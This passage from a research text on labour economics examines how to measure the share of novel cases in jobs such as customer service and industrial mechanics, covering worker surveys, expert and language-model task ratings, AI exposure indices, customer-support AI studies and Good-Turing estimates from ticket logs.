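Answers about learning vary more between occupations. Eurofound's *Trends in job quality*, which presents the first results of the 2024 round, reports that 76% of workers in the EU say their job involves learning. The figure is 92% for professionals, 58% for plant and machine operators, and 40% for workers in elementary occupations such as cleaning and labouring. Eurofound reports an even wider gap for making difficult decisions, with 62 percentage points between the highest and lowest occupational groups.

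Clerical workers, who include most customer service staff, score 79% on this item, and craft workers, who include industrial mechanics, score 75%. It is surprising that clerical work shows slightly more novelty than craft work, though the rest of the ranking makes sense. A likely reason is that people can learn new things at work without meeting a new problem. A customer service representative has to learn this year's products, a revised returns policy and another version of the software, all of which somebody else has already written down.

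Autor and Handel (2013), in *Putting Tasks to the Test*, analysed a survey that asked 1,333 American workers a more specific question, how often they faced problems that took at least 30 minutes to solve well. The survey also asked how much of the day they spent on short, repetitive tasks. The mechanics' group came out ahead by both measures.

| | Group with customer service representatives | Group with industrial mechanics |
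|---|---|---|
| Job involves learning new things (EU) | 79% (clerical) | 75% (craft) |
| Problems of 30 minutes or more every day (US) | 35% (clerical) | 52% (construction and repair) |
| Short, repetitive tasks almost all the time (US) | 43% (clerical) | 19% (construction and repair) |

These groups are broad, so the figures also include bookkeepers and bricklayers. Still, the American pattern fits the two O\*NET job descriptions more closely.

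Answers to the 30-minute question can also be roughly converted into time spent, unlike answers to the European items. Someone with at least one such problem a day spends at least 2.5 hours of a 40-hour week on them, or 6.25%. Someone with one a week spends at least 1.25%. In the clerical group, 35.2% reported long problems daily and another 31.6% weekly, so the group spent at least 0.352 × 6.25% + 0.316 × 1.25% = 2.6% of its time on them. The same calculation for construction and repair gives at least 3.7%.

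These figures are minimums, and the true ones could be many times higher. They also measure problems that take a long time to solve, which need not be new. For example, an experienced clerk may spend an hour every month reconciling a messy account.

### The Labouring Capacity Index

The most ambitious attempt to measure this side of work is a German study, *Erfahrung oder Routine?* ("Experience or Routine?"), by the sociologists Pfeiffer and Suphan (2015). They objected to forecasts such as Frey and Osborne's, which put 47% of American jobs at high risk from computers, because they thought such forecasts assumed that people who work with machines do routine work. But German sociologists had watched people run computer-controlled machine tools and highly automated plants for more than twenty years, and reported that experienced operators relied on intuition, their senses and a feel for the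 process to prevent breakdowns or react to them quickly.

Automated production should leave people with irregular work, because the machine does the job when everything runs normally. The operator steps in when a batch of material is slightly off or a sensor gives readings that can't be right. As the machine becomes more reliable, disturbances make up a larger share of the remaining human work, just as self-service raises the share of new issues among those that reach a support desk.

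To measure this, Pfeiffer and Suphan built an index from 18 items in a 2012 survey of German workers by two federal institutes, BIBB and BAuA.

| Part of the index | Items | What the items cover |
|---|---|---|
| Handling complexity | 3 | How often the worker solves problems and makes decisions, alone or with others |
| Unpredictable situations | 7 | Dealing with the unforeseen, and acting under time pressure with too little information or skill, or where mistakes could have larger consequences |
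| Growing complexity | 7 | Changes in tools, materials or organisation over the past two years, and increased stress |
| Learning from experience | 1 | How much such learning matters in the job; multiplies the rest |

Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that the worker has to cope with more complexity, unpredictability and change. Of all workers, 71.2% scored above 0.5, 19.7% scored zero, and only about 9% fell in between. A multiplier could explain why so few fell in between, because anyone who scores zero on it gets zero overall, whatever their other 17 answers. Pfeiffer and Suphan caution that some of the zeros reflect the limited choice of items.

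Industrial mechanics and toolmakers averaged 0.622, compared with 0.662 for managing directors and business consultants, 0.673 for engineers and technicians, and 0.690 for the core IT occupations. If machine work were routine in the sense of the forecasts, the mechanics should have scored near the bottom. In mechanical engineering, the industry that builds the machines, 81.2% of workers scored above 0.5, compared with 78.8% in IT. Scores varied widely among low-skilled jobs, and some were above average.

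This is fairly convincing evidence against lumping all machine work together. It agrees with the workplace studies and with the American finding that people in construction and repair face long problems more often than clerks do. But the index is much too high as an estimate of novelty, for two reasons related to how it was constructed.

Seven of the 17 items that the multiplier acts on concern recent change and stress. If the three main parts count equally and the multiplier is 1, a customer service representative who scores 0.3 for complexity, 0.3 for unpredictable situations and 0 for recent change has an index of 0.2. If the company then replaces its software, reorganises the teams and cuts the time allowed per call, the score for recent change could rise to 0.9. The index would then be 0.5, although customers are asking the same questions. New software does create unfamiliar cases for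 a few weeks, but an item covering two years doesn't distinguish that from a permanent condition. Time pressure, which counts towards unpredictable situations, can also be high in familiar work such as warehouse packing.

The multiplier causes another problem, because learning from experience matters most where past cases help with the next one. A mechanic who catches a failing bearing early because they have seen two hundred others gets credit in the index for drawing on experience, even though the work is familiar. In a job where no case resembled any other, long experience would be worth less. The index therefore combines unforeseen events with the past examples that make them manageable.

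In *The "future of employment" on the shop floor*, Pfeiffer (2018) uses the index to argue that production jobs are less open to computerisation than forecasters had assumed. But Pfeiffer also concludes, correctly, that whether new robots and algorithms could take over this work "is not a question of routine", which limits what we can infer from a high score about future employment.

The German survey has a better question for measuring novelty. Workers report how often they face new tasks that they first have to think their way into, with answers from "often" to "never". Used alone, this question would not measure stress or reorganisation, and researchers could compare the answers across occupations. But it would still measure novelty relative to each worker's own past experience.

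### New to whom, and how often

That last difficulty affects every survey in this section. Workers can report whether a problem was new to them, but they rarely know whether a colleague solved it last year, let alone whether an AI system's training data included something like it.

The error can be very large in jobs with high staff turnover. For example, a call centre might handle 1,000 equally common kinds of problem, all of them in its knowledge base, with each representative taking 50 calls a day. After five days, a new recruit would have taken 250 calls, and the chance that the next problem was one they had never met would be 0.999²⁵⁰, or 78%. After 60 working days, it would be 5%. Surveying the recruit in the first week and again three months later would give very different results, although none of the problems were ever new to the organisation. Real problems are not equally common,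 so a recruit would meet the frequent ones sooner and keep meeting unfamiliar rare ones for longer.

Workers can also understate novelty. A veteran may say that nothing surprises them any more because they have become good at improvising, or because they sort every call into one of a dozen familiar types. The word "unforeseen" also doesn't specify how finely to distinguish one problem from another. Nobody can foresee which customer will call next or what they will want, so in one sense all of a customer service representative's work is unforeseen. Nobody foresees a particular burst pipe either, but repairing one is routine for a plumber.

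The percentage of workers who report unforeseen problems doesn't measure how much time they spend on them. If 80% of workers say their job involves such problems, the average novelty share could be as low as 1%, if each of them spends half an hour a week on them, or close to 80%, if they do nothing else. Asking how often the problems occur narrows this range a little. To measure the share, a survey would have to ask how many hours of the past week workers spent on problems for which they had looked for an earlier example and found none. Their answers would be imperfect, but could be divided by total hours worked to estimate the share.

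Repeating a survey shows whether the mix of work is changing, which may become more useful as AI spreads. Eurofound reports that people who use generative AI tend to have fewer monotonous tasks. AI may have taken over those tasks, or people with varied jobs may have been the first to adopt it. Interviewing the same workers before and after they adopt AI could distinguish between these explanations.

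### Differences within an occupation

Surveys record each person's answers, so unlike occupational databases, they show how much people with the same job title differ.

Autor and Handel checked how well a worker's detailed occupation predicted each answer. For the frequency of long problems, the correlation was 0.65. Squaring this gives 0.42, so 42% of the variation was between occupations and 58% was between workers in the same occupation. The 42% overestimates the differences between occupations, because the sample had 241 occupations with only five or six workers in each, and averages over so few people differ by chance. The standard correction lowers it to about 30%. Occupation predicted physical work much better, with a correlation of 0.79.

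Some of the variation within occupations must be noise. Two people with identical jobs may understand "problem" differently, or one of them may have had a bad week. Autor and Handel therefore checked whether the differences were related to pay and interview language. They combined solving long problems with reading long documents, using mathematics and managing people into a scale of "abstract" tasks. Workers one standard deviation higher on this scale earned about 7% more than others in the same occupation who did similar amounts of repetitive and physical work. Workers who took the interview in Spanish scored 0.61 standard deviations lower than people in the same occupation with similar education and experience. Random misunderstanding of the questions wouldn't produce either pattern, so at least part of the variation is real, and employers seem to assign demanding cases unevenly.

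The workers' answers also agree only loosely with O\*NET. After averaging answers within occupations, Autor and Handel found a correlation of 0.65 between their abstract scale and its O\*NET counterpart, and 0.48 for routine tasks. The weaker correlation for routine tasks may be partly due to the survey's routine scale, which combines repetition with a lack of face-to-face contact. A customer service job done by telephone therefore counts as more routine than one done at a counter.

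In customer service, differences of this kind are partly deliberate, because many support centres pass difficult calls from a first line of staff to a second. If the novelty share for the occupation is 12%, as in the earlier invented example, each representative might spend 12% of the week on novel cases, or one in five might spend 60% and the other four none. In the second case, an AI system that could handle only familiar cases could do all the work of four in five representatives.

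## Ratings of tasks by experts and by language models

Surveys of workers are slow and seldom go through an occupation task by task. Most forecasters have therefore relied on others to rate the tasks, first AI researchers, then hired annotators, and since 2023 mostly language models. These raters could in principle estimate the missing probabilities pᵢ, but nearly all of them have instead judged whether a machine could do the task or speed it up.

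### From 70 occupations to 19,000 tasks

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, started from whole occupations and is the source of the 47% figure. According to Epoch AI, AI researchers judged whether machines could fully take over each of 70 occupations in the near future, regardless of whether anyone would want them to. Frey and Osborne then picked nine O\*NET variables that they considered bottlenecks for AI, covering perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They fitted a statistical classifier to predict the researchers' labels from the nine scores, then used it to estimate a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations.

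Of the nine variables, originality is the closest to novelty. But O\*NET OnLine doesn't list it among the main abilities of either representatives or mechanics, so it does little to distinguish a mechanic who sees an unfamiliar fault every week from a representative who reads from a script.

The labels also went out of date. Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, compared the 2013 probabilities with how much of each occupation's work consists of language. Occupations that depended more on language tended to look safer in 2013, with a correlation of −0.40 across 618 occupations. GPT-4's ratings ten years later put planning and design at the exposed end and physical work with tools at the safe end, the reverse of the 2013 probabilities. The ratings changed because they concerned a different technology, not because planning had become familiar work, which is a good reason not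 to use a rating of what machines can do as a rating of how new the cases are.

Later researchers mostly rated tasks instead of whole jobs, because a machine usually takes over only parts of a job. This change alone lowered estimates of the risk of automation considerably. Epoch AI reports that Arntz and colleagues (2016) put only 9% of jobs across OECD countries at high risk once they allowed for differences in tasks.

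Most recent work copies the rubric from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. People with experience of GPT models, and GPT-4 itself, judged whether AI could halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. They sorted tasks into four classes of exposure on this basis.

| Class | Could AI halve the time at equal quality? | Usual weight |
|---|---|---|
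| E0 | No | 0 |
| E1 | Yes, with a chatbot alone | 1 |
| E2 | Only with further software built on top of it | ½ |
| E3 | Only if it can also handle images | ½ |

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rewrote the definitions for the AI systems of 2026 but kept the test. In their version, a task belongs in E1 if a chatbot alone would shorten the work "at equivalent quality by at least half". One of their examples of E2 is a tool that suggests replies to customer service agents while fetching the customer's account details. A chatbot alone is limited here by its lack of access to the account, and the customer's question may be one that thousands of people have asked before.

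The E1 test constrains novelty only loosely. Suppose AI cuts the time for familiar cases to a quarter and doesn't help with novel ones. If novel cases take up a share p of the original time on a task, the task now takes p + 0.25(1 − p) of that time, which is half or less when p is at most one third. A task with no novel cases and a task that spends 30% of its time on them would both be rated E1.

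An E0 rating also doesn't imply that a task requires much novelty. Fitting a new bearing is E0 because a chatbot can't do physical work, and it is still E0 when a mechanic does it for the two-hundredth time.

### Asking the people who do the work

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, surveyed workers for its 2025 index. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, sampled 2,861 of the 29,753 tasks in Poland's occupational classification. They asked 1,640 people employed in Poland to score how far generative AI could automate tasks from their own broad occupational group. This produced 52,558 answers, about 18 per task and 32 per person.

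A smaller group of Polish and international experts then reviewed a large sample of these tasks in several Delphi-style rounds, in which experts give their judgements, see how the others answered and reconsider. The team then fed the human scores into an AI model, which generated scores for the full Polish list and for the international classification of occupations. People had rated fewer than 10% of the Polish tasks, so most of the scores are predictions of how people would have rated them. Clerical occupations were rated the most exposed, and the top exposure category contains 3.3% of employment worldwide.

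Asking workers is an improvement, since they know which parts of a task are fiddly. But the occupational groups are very broad. Call-centre staff and payroll clerks are both in the clerical group, so some of the people scoring a call-centre task may never have done it. The scores also measure the potential for automation, which depends on novelty and on everything else that makes a task easier or harder for a machine.

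Gmyrek and colleagues could easily have asked people how often each task brings up a case with no precedent. They recorded how familiar people were with the tasks they scored, so an analyst could have kept only the answers of those who knew the work. The result would have been by far the largest body of task-level evidence on novelty.

### Ratings that come closer to novelty

A few researchers have rated properties of tasks that are nearer to the subject. The nearest is probably the data score in the index by Schaal, which measures how many digital examples of a task exist. Three language models gave each task a 0, 1 or 2. The instructions included a worked example for each score:

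- Debugging software gets a 2, because programming forums and code archives contain an enormous number of examples.
- Working out business requirements with software architects and analysts gets a 1, because some of it survives in documents.
- Adjusting industrial machinery by feel and sound gets a 0, because little exists beyond basic manuals.

Unlike most ratings, this scale makes explicit which past examples it counts, namely those that exist in digital form. The score therefore gives some indication of an AI system's past examples but very little of a worker's. It also applies to the task as a whole, and individual cases can still be new. There are billions of examples of debugging, for instance, but a new bug may resemble none of them. In terms of Gans's model, Schaal's score counts the knowledge points in a region, while novelty depends on the distance between the next case and the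 nearest knowledge point.

Higher values of Schaal's tacit knowledge score mean less tacit knowledge, and a 2 means the task requires hardly any. The negative correlation between this score and the data score therefore appears to mean that tasks requiring more tacit knowledge have more digital data on average, which reverses the reading given earlier. This is probably because the instructions treat seniority as a sign of tacit knowledge, and the senior work of managers and scientists also produces many records. A mechanic's ability to hear a bad bearing is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, but a rater who follows these instructions would be scoring years of training.

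In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) rate how much reasoning an activity requires by imagining a manual for it. Three language models applied this test to 23,850 combinations of tasks and activities in O\*NET, and the researchers weighted the results by employment and estimated working time.

| Level | What a manual could do | Share of US working time |
|---|---|---|
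| C0, self-evident | Nothing, since nobody needs one | 6.4% |
| C1, procedural | Set out the complete procedure | 44.6% |
| C2, contextual judgement | Give guidelines for the worker to weigh up | 42.7% |
| C3, expert synthesis | Refer the reader to a specialist | 6.3% |
| C4, discovery | The worker is writing the manual | 0.1% |

C3 mostly captures expertise, although its definition mentions recognising novel patterns. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga give a chiropractor's diagnosis as an example, and most of the backs a chiropractor sees must be much like earlier ones. The sum of the last two rows, 6.4%, is therefore not a good measure of the novelty share of the American economy.

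C4 accounts for only 0.1% of working time nationally. Yet a support analyst who solves an unfamiliar fault and writes it up for the knowledge base is literally writing the manual, and in Joslin's example a careful analyst does this for about 20% of tickets. Support work may well be unusual, but the larger reason for the gap is surely that each activity gets a single label, which describes its usual content. If every task in the economy involved novel cases 12% of the time, and the raters correctly labelled each task by what it normally involves, the measured share of novel work would be zero.

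Gao and Huang divided 1,961 of O\*NET's work activities into 15,817 "micro-actions", about eight for each activity. Four language models each drafted a sequence of steps for an activity, read the others' drafts and voted. The researchers kept a draft if at least three of the four models agreed, used stronger models to settle contested cases, and discarded 126 activities on which agreement stayed low. For a plumber repairing a burst pipe, for example, the steps include taking the request, choosing tools, calming the customer, finding the leak, cutting out the damaged section, testing the repair and collecting payment.

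Splitting tasks into micro-actions helps show where novelty could enter. Finding a leak may require novelty, but collecting payment rarely does. A customer service call can be split into identifying the customer, opening the account, working out what went wrong, fixing it and logging the result. Most of the novelty is probably in working out what went wrong. About 36% of all micro-actions were generic ones, such as reviewing, documenting and following up, which occur in every occupation.

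However, a micro-action is a smaller piece of a typical case. It doesn't distinguish a typical leak from a strange one, and without durations it can't be used to calculate shares of working time. The voting may even filter out unusual work, because activities that people carry out differently each time are presumably the hardest to agree on, and some of those may be among the 126 that Gao and Huang dropped. Nobody has yet asked plumbers whether the steps are right. In Gao and Huang's human check, three annotators instead sorted 150 micro-actions by the kind of intelligence required, such as linguistic or physical. They agreed very well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

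### How far the answers depend on the method

No index measures the novelty share itself, so the best guide to how such ratings would behave is how exposure ratings change with the method. Mouchel and colleagues tested this by having seven open-weight language models rate all 18,796 tasks in O\*NET twice. In one run, the models saw only the task, the occupation and a short description. In the other, they also received news and research passages about AI, survey data on working conditions, and instructions to split the task into steps and judge it by the step that takes the most time.

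The researchers then combined the seven models' scores, weighting them either equally or to bring the result closer to the tasks people use Claude for. They counted the American workers in occupations with an exposure score above 0.5.

| | Equal weights | Weights fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra context | 69.0 million (53%) | 49.9 million (38%) |
| With the extra context | 39.0 million (30%) | 30.1 million (23%) |

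When the same models rate the same tasks using the same definitions, the share of the workforce above the threshold ranges from a quarter to a half. GPT-4's labels from 2023 put 36.2 million workers above it.

The ½ in the exposure score matters even more. It is the credit a task gets when the time saving depends on further software or on image processing, and data cannot determine the right value. With the 2023 labels, 5.5 million workers have exposure scores above 0.5 if these tasks get no credit, and 74.1 million do if they get full credit. In the version with context and equal weights, the range is narrower, from 13.9 to 48.7 million.

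Individual models also differ in how high they score tasks. On the same tasks and with the same context, the lowest-scoring of the seven models averaged 0.205 and the highest-scoring averaged 0.369. Fitting the weights to Claude use gave about half the total weight to the lowest-scoring model. Mouchel and colleagues explain that 92% of the tasks showed no recorded use, so giving more weight to a model that tended to score low improved the fit.

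Rankings were much more consistent than score levels across different sets of ratings. The final index and the 2023 labels have a rank correlation of 0.92 across occupations at the usual weight of ½. Schaal used a completely different prompt from Eloundou and colleagues, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.72. Correlations between pairs of Schaal's three models ranged from 0.60 to 0.81.

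Agreement on individual tasks is weaker. In the counts that Mouchel and colleagues publish, their final labels match the 2023 labels on 65% of tasks, and Cohen's kappa calculated from those counts is 0.42. The rubric, the models and the prompt all changed between the two, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the differences. Some occupations' scores changed greatly, with court reporters falling from 0.96 to 0.21 and market research analysts rising from 0.50 to 0.89.

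A reliable ranking is enough for many purposes, such as testing whether employment fell more in exposed occupations. But a forecast that uses the novelty share depends on its level, such as whether it is 5% or 20%. If estimates of novelty shares varied as much between language models as estimates of exposure do, the choice of model alone could nearly double the answer.

### Language models as raters

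Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga ran their whole classification with language models for under $100, and anyone can repeat it when O\*NET publishes new data or better models appear. Boredom doesn't affect a model's ratings, even after hundreds of occupations. Models also start each rating with no memory of their earlier answers, which is useful when a researcher wants a fresh judgement.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga got fairly consistent labels when they ran their procedure three times from scratch on 420 tasks. The manual-test labels matched 74% of the time when each model worked alone, and 86% after the models had read one another's reasoning. Nearly half of the disagreements were over whether an activity was C1 or C2. That distinction matters little for their purpose, because AI can help with both. It would matter more for an estimate of novelty, because it separates work that a written procedure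 covers fully from work that it does not.

Models can agree after discussion and still be wrong, because they learned from much of the same text and can share a mistake. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga warn that models tend to overrate the difficulty of tasks done by prestigious professions, even simple ones such as a surgeon dictating notes. Schaal found that one model rated pharmacy, forest and library technicians all as highly exposed, apparently because of the word "technician". Mouchel and colleagues had people compare some labels during development, but set the results aside because the researchers had picked tasks that favoured their own index.

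The more basic problem is that the general task statements the models read leave out one-off incidents. A model rating "resolve customers' billing complaints" can't consider the customer whose account was merged with a dead relative's. Human raters working from the same statement can't either, unless they have done the job and remember such incidents.

The statements can also be outdated. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga note that O\*NET still listed developing film in a darkroom among photographers' skills.

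A language model has some knowledge of people's work from the many accounts in its training data, but these accounts could bias its ratings in either direction. People write at length about support calls that nobody could explain and rarely about routine password resets, which could lead the model to overestimate novelty. Manuals and job advertisements describe the standard procedure, which could lead it to underestimate novelty. It is hard to know which effect would be larger without comparing the ratings against real cases.

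Language models are probably more useful for rating single cases than whole tasks. For example, a researcher can give a model a closed support ticket and the help articles that existed on the day it arrived, then ask whether someone could have resolved the ticket by following one of those articles or changing it slightly. This question is well defined, and experts can check a sample of the model's answers.

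### A protocol for eliciting a novelty share

None of these indices directly estimates the novelty share, but their designs suggest how to do so. Mouchel and colleagues recommend choosing tasks at random and having people experienced in the occupation label them. The Delphi rounds of the ILO index show how to use disagreement. The procedure below combines these ideas with the definition of a novel case, using a telephone company's support desk as the example.

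1. **State the record.** Everyone should judge novelty against the same examples, such as all articles in the company's knowledge base on 1 March, together with what a representative learns in the first year. An analyst interested in AI would choose the material that the AI system can consult. For a mechanic, the record might be the plant's repair log and the manufacturers' manuals. Each record needs its own estimate.

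2. **List the tasks and ask for hours.** Raters start from O\*NET's tasks, add an entry for "anything else", and divide their last five working days among them. This supplies the weights wᵢ. Asking about particular days is better than asking about a typical week, because people construct a typical week by forgetting the odd parts.

3. **Agree on anchor cases.** Raters first see about ten real cases with the answers. The four customer requests used earlier would be a good start. The refund and the rambling message are familiar, and so is the new tariff if the price list is in the record. The fault from last night's update is novel only until its solution is in the knowledge base. Raters then sort another twenty cases alone. If they agree poorly, the definition needs rewriting before anyone gives a percentage.

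4. **Ask for a share of time, with a range.** For each task the question could be: "Of every 100 minutes you spent on this, how many went on cases that you could not have settled by using or slightly adapting something in the record?" Raters give a low figure and a high figure first, chosen so that they would expect the truth to fall between them eight times out of ten, and only then a best guess. Starting with the best guess tends to make the range too narrow.

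5. **Use several raters and keep them apart at first.** A dozen people would be a reasonable start, including recent recruits, veterans and some of the second-line staff who receive the difficult calls. After answering alone, they read one another's reasons without names and may revise. The analyst should publish both rounds, since a group can talk itself into agreement. If language models also give ratings, those belong in a separate column.

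6. **Calibrate against logged cases.** Some of the tasks will have records from which an analyst can work out the true share of time. Suppose raters put three such tasks at 10%, 20% and 40%, and the records show 6%, 12% and 24%. They overestimate by the same proportion each time, so an estimate of 25% for a task without records should come down to 15%. Real errors will be much less tidy, and the correction will need far more than three tasks.

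The final figure has to reflect the ranges in the raters' estimates. In the earlier invented example, a representative spent 50% of the week on orders and bills, 30% on technical faults and 20% on notes, with novelty shares of 5%, 30% and 2%. Suppose the raters' ranges for these shares are 2–10%, 15–45% and 0–5%. Weighted by time, the low ends add up to an overall share of 5.5% and the high ends to 19.5%. If the errors on the three tasks are independent, they partly cancel, and the range shrinks to roughly 7–17%. But the errors are probably not independent, because a rater with a broad idea of what counts as new will apply it to every task, so the wider range is safer to report.

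The analyst can also use the logged cases to check the raters' ranges. If raters expected eight in ten ranges to contain the true figure and only half do, the ranges are too narrow and the analyst should widen them everywhere. A correction learned from support tickets may not apply at all to a mechanic whose plant keeps no usable log. It would be better to have a few mechanics write down every job for a month, with the time it took and whether anything in the manuals or the repair log would have settled it.

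## How often cases recur in records of work

A company that logs every customer query can count how often each kind of problem comes up and use the counts to correct raters' guesses. It can also compare how well people handle common and rare problems with and without AI.

### Common and rare problems in customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents while a large American software company introduced an AI assistant. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat from small businesses in the United States. A chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent diagnosing the problem. The assistant, a version of OpenAI's GPT further trained on customer support conversations, suggested replies and linked to internal documents. Agents could ignore it, and it made no suggestion when it had too little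 training data for a situation.

The company gave agents access in stages, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because it could train only a few at a time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare agents who had the assistant with those who didn't yet. On average, access raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15%. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 resolutions per hour, while those with more than a year's experience gained almost nothing.

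To see whether the type of problem mattered, the researchers had another language model, Google's Gemini, label 5,000 randomly chosen chats in one to three words each. They grouped these labels into about 50 topics, used Gemini to assign the other chats to those topics, and ranked the topics by frequency.

| Topics, from most to least common | Share of chats | Change in chat duration with AI |
|---|---|---|
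| Payroll and taxes; account access | 50% | −10.7% |
| Next 5 topics | 25% | −11.5% |
| Next 9 topics | 15% | −13.6% |
| All remaining topics | 10% | −11.8% |

The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that help with common problems, such as resetting a password, adds little because even new agents know how to solve them. Agents have less experience with moderately rare problems, but the assistant's training data still included enough examples for it to be useful. For the rarest topics, the training data may have been sparse too.

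They also ranked topics by how often each agent had met them, controlling for how common the topic was overall. The time saved rose steadily, from 10.0% for the topics an agent had met most often to 14.2% for those met least often. So among problems about equally familiar to the AI, it helped more with those less familiar to the agent.

The saving for the rarest topics is 1.8 percentage points below the peak, with a standard error of about 1.1 if the two estimates are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 2.9-point gap between the peak and the most common topics, which has a standard error of about 1.0.

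None of the topics in the rarest tenth of chats was really new. The analysis covers about 2.1 million chats, so that tenth contains some 210,000, spread over fewer than 40 topics, or more than 5,000 chats per topic on average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out chats that Gemini labelled "other" or "unsure", where one would expect to find the strangest cases. They say in one passage that over 98% of chats had a topic, and in another that 85% did, so the omitted group could be less than 2% of chats or 15%, which is larger than the rarest tenth.

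The topic labels are also rough. When three people sorted 100 chats into the same categories, all three agreed on only 30 of them. Mislabelled chats make the frequency groups more alike, so the true differences may be larger than those in the table.

The experiment compares agents with AI to agents without it, so it doesn't show how the AI would do alone. A large time saving could mean that the AI is good at a problem or that people are slow at it.

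### What later evidence adds

Language models have improved a great deal since 2021. Later studies of support work mostly compare workers or types of failure rather than comparing common problems with rare ones, but they help show what makes a case hard for AI.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report an experiment from early 2024 with 5,940 fairly new agents at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. An AI assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access to it cut the time agents took to identify the problem by 7.9%, but the length of the whole chat by only 1.1%. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back about the same problem within three days. The agents already had standard procedures and a searchable library of replies, so AI probably had less to add than in 40-minute technical chats. Service quality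 fell among the agents who had the best ratings beforehand.

In August 2024, Alibaba let an AI system handle some customer chats under human supervision. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, found that Alibaba classified 5.8% of chats as standardised enough for the system. The system took on 11,069 chats and finished 35% of them without a human. A monitoring algorithm judged another 44% to be beyond the system's capability and passed them to a person. In the remaining 21%, the algorithm detected an unhappy customer or the supervisor chose to step in. If the system had taken on every eligible chat and finished the same share, it would have handled about 2% of all chats alone.

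Many of the other 98% of chats must have been familiar, because the workers followed decision trees for common situations. A simpler chatbot had tried to help each customer first, which probably removed many of the easiest queries. Alibaba was also cautious in choosing which chats were eligible during its first months of using the system.

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes software that carries out a step only when its confidence is above a set threshold, and otherwise leaves the step to a human operator. In a trial with about 15,000 customers per group, it cut operators' active time by 39% without lowering the quality of support. Novel cases do less harm in such a system, provided that the software's confidence drops when they occur.

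Two other studies suggest that familiar problems can also be hard for AI. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested AI agents on simulated complaints. They did relatively well when the problem and the remedy were clear, as with disputed charges or faulty deliveries, but struggled when they had to draw out the facts over several messages. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 agents and over 250,000 conversations. According to Wang and colleagues, AI help in that experiment sped up replies but did poorly when the company had already let the customer down. For example, a customer whose second replacement kettle has arrived broken has a common problem, but handling it takes some tact.

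### Estimating the chance of a new kind of case

A log of cases can also supply the missing probability pᵢ, the chance that a case of a given task is novel. It isn't enough to count the kinds of case in the log, because some kinds simply haven't come up yet. The statistician I. J. Good published a solution in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's from their wartime codebreaking. The Good-Turing estimate is

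chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of cases in the log and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once.

This works because a ticket in a log of 1,000 would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999 if and only if its kind appears once in the log. So f₁/n is the share of logged tickets that would have been new in this sense, and the next ticket should be about as likely to be new.

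The result depends heavily on grain, meaning how finely the analyst describes cases. The table below applies the formula to the same 1,000 support tickets, sorted in three ways. (The counts are invented.)

| Example of a kind | Kinds seen exactly once | Chance that the next ticket is of an unseen kind |
|---|---|---|
| Billing query | 5 | 0.5% |
| Charged twice for one order | 60 | 6% |
| Charged twice for one order after paying part of it with a voucher | 400 | 40% |

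Leake's test of similarity can determine which row to use, though the formula can't. Under this test, two tickets are of the same kind if the solution to one would settle the other with small changes, so a ticket of an unseen kind is a novel case in the sense used here. With a finer grain, the estimate also counts as novel many tickets that a representative could handle by slightly adapting an old answer.

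Chance affects the estimate less than grain does, but its effect isn't negligible. A common approximation for the standard error is √(f₁ + 2f₂ − f₁²/n) / n, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If f₂ is 20 in the middle row, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the 95% range is roughly 4% to 8%.

An analyst still has to convert this share of tickets into a share of working time. If each of the 60 one-of-a-kind tickets took three times as long as each of the others, the estimate would rise from 6% to 16%.

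### When the estimate goes wrong

The most important assumption is that the mix of cases is stable, so each new ticket is like a random draw from the same pool. This is often false in customer service. *Evidence-in-the-Loop (2026)*, which examines a deployed customer service system, describes customers' requests, product policies and support knowledge as changing continuously. If a log ends the day before a product launch, an estimate based on it will understate the share of new kinds of cases in the following week.

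New problems also tend to arrive in bursts, and the formula may then not count them at all. Suppose software updates cause 20 new faults over ten weeks, and each fault produces ten tickets within a day or two. No fault appears exactly once, so none adds to f₁. Yet 20 of the tickets, or 2% of a log of 1,000, were the first of their kind when they arrived.

An analyst can avoid this by replaying the log in order. For example, they can treat the first nine months as the record, then go through the tenth month ticket by ticket and count those with no earlier match. This method still assumes that new kinds of ticket will keep appearing at about the same rate, but not that the kinds themselves will stay the same.

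The estimate also depends on the length of the log. As a log grows, fewer kinds of case remain unseen, so an occupation with 1,000 logged tickets would look more novel than one with 100,000, even if the work were equally repetitive. If staff remember cases from before the log began, the estimate will overstate how much is new to them.

The log must also include the hard cases. If representatives transfer unusual faults to engineers, who record them in another system, the representatives' log will make the company's work look more familiar than it is, though it may still be accurate for the representatives' own jobs.

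Sorting errors can matter most when true novelty is low. If an analyst mistakenly gives 10 of 1,000 ordinary tickets unique labels, the estimate rises by one percentage point, which would triple the 0.5% in the top row.

### Counts from real tickets

Oliya, Sawczuk and Białobrzeski (2026), in *RAILS*, describe how Zendesk, a maker of customer support software, sorts tickets by topic. For each ticket, the system retrieves the most similar existing labels. A language model then reuses one of them, writes a new one or marks the ticket as having no real content. The system also merges new labels that nearly match old ones.

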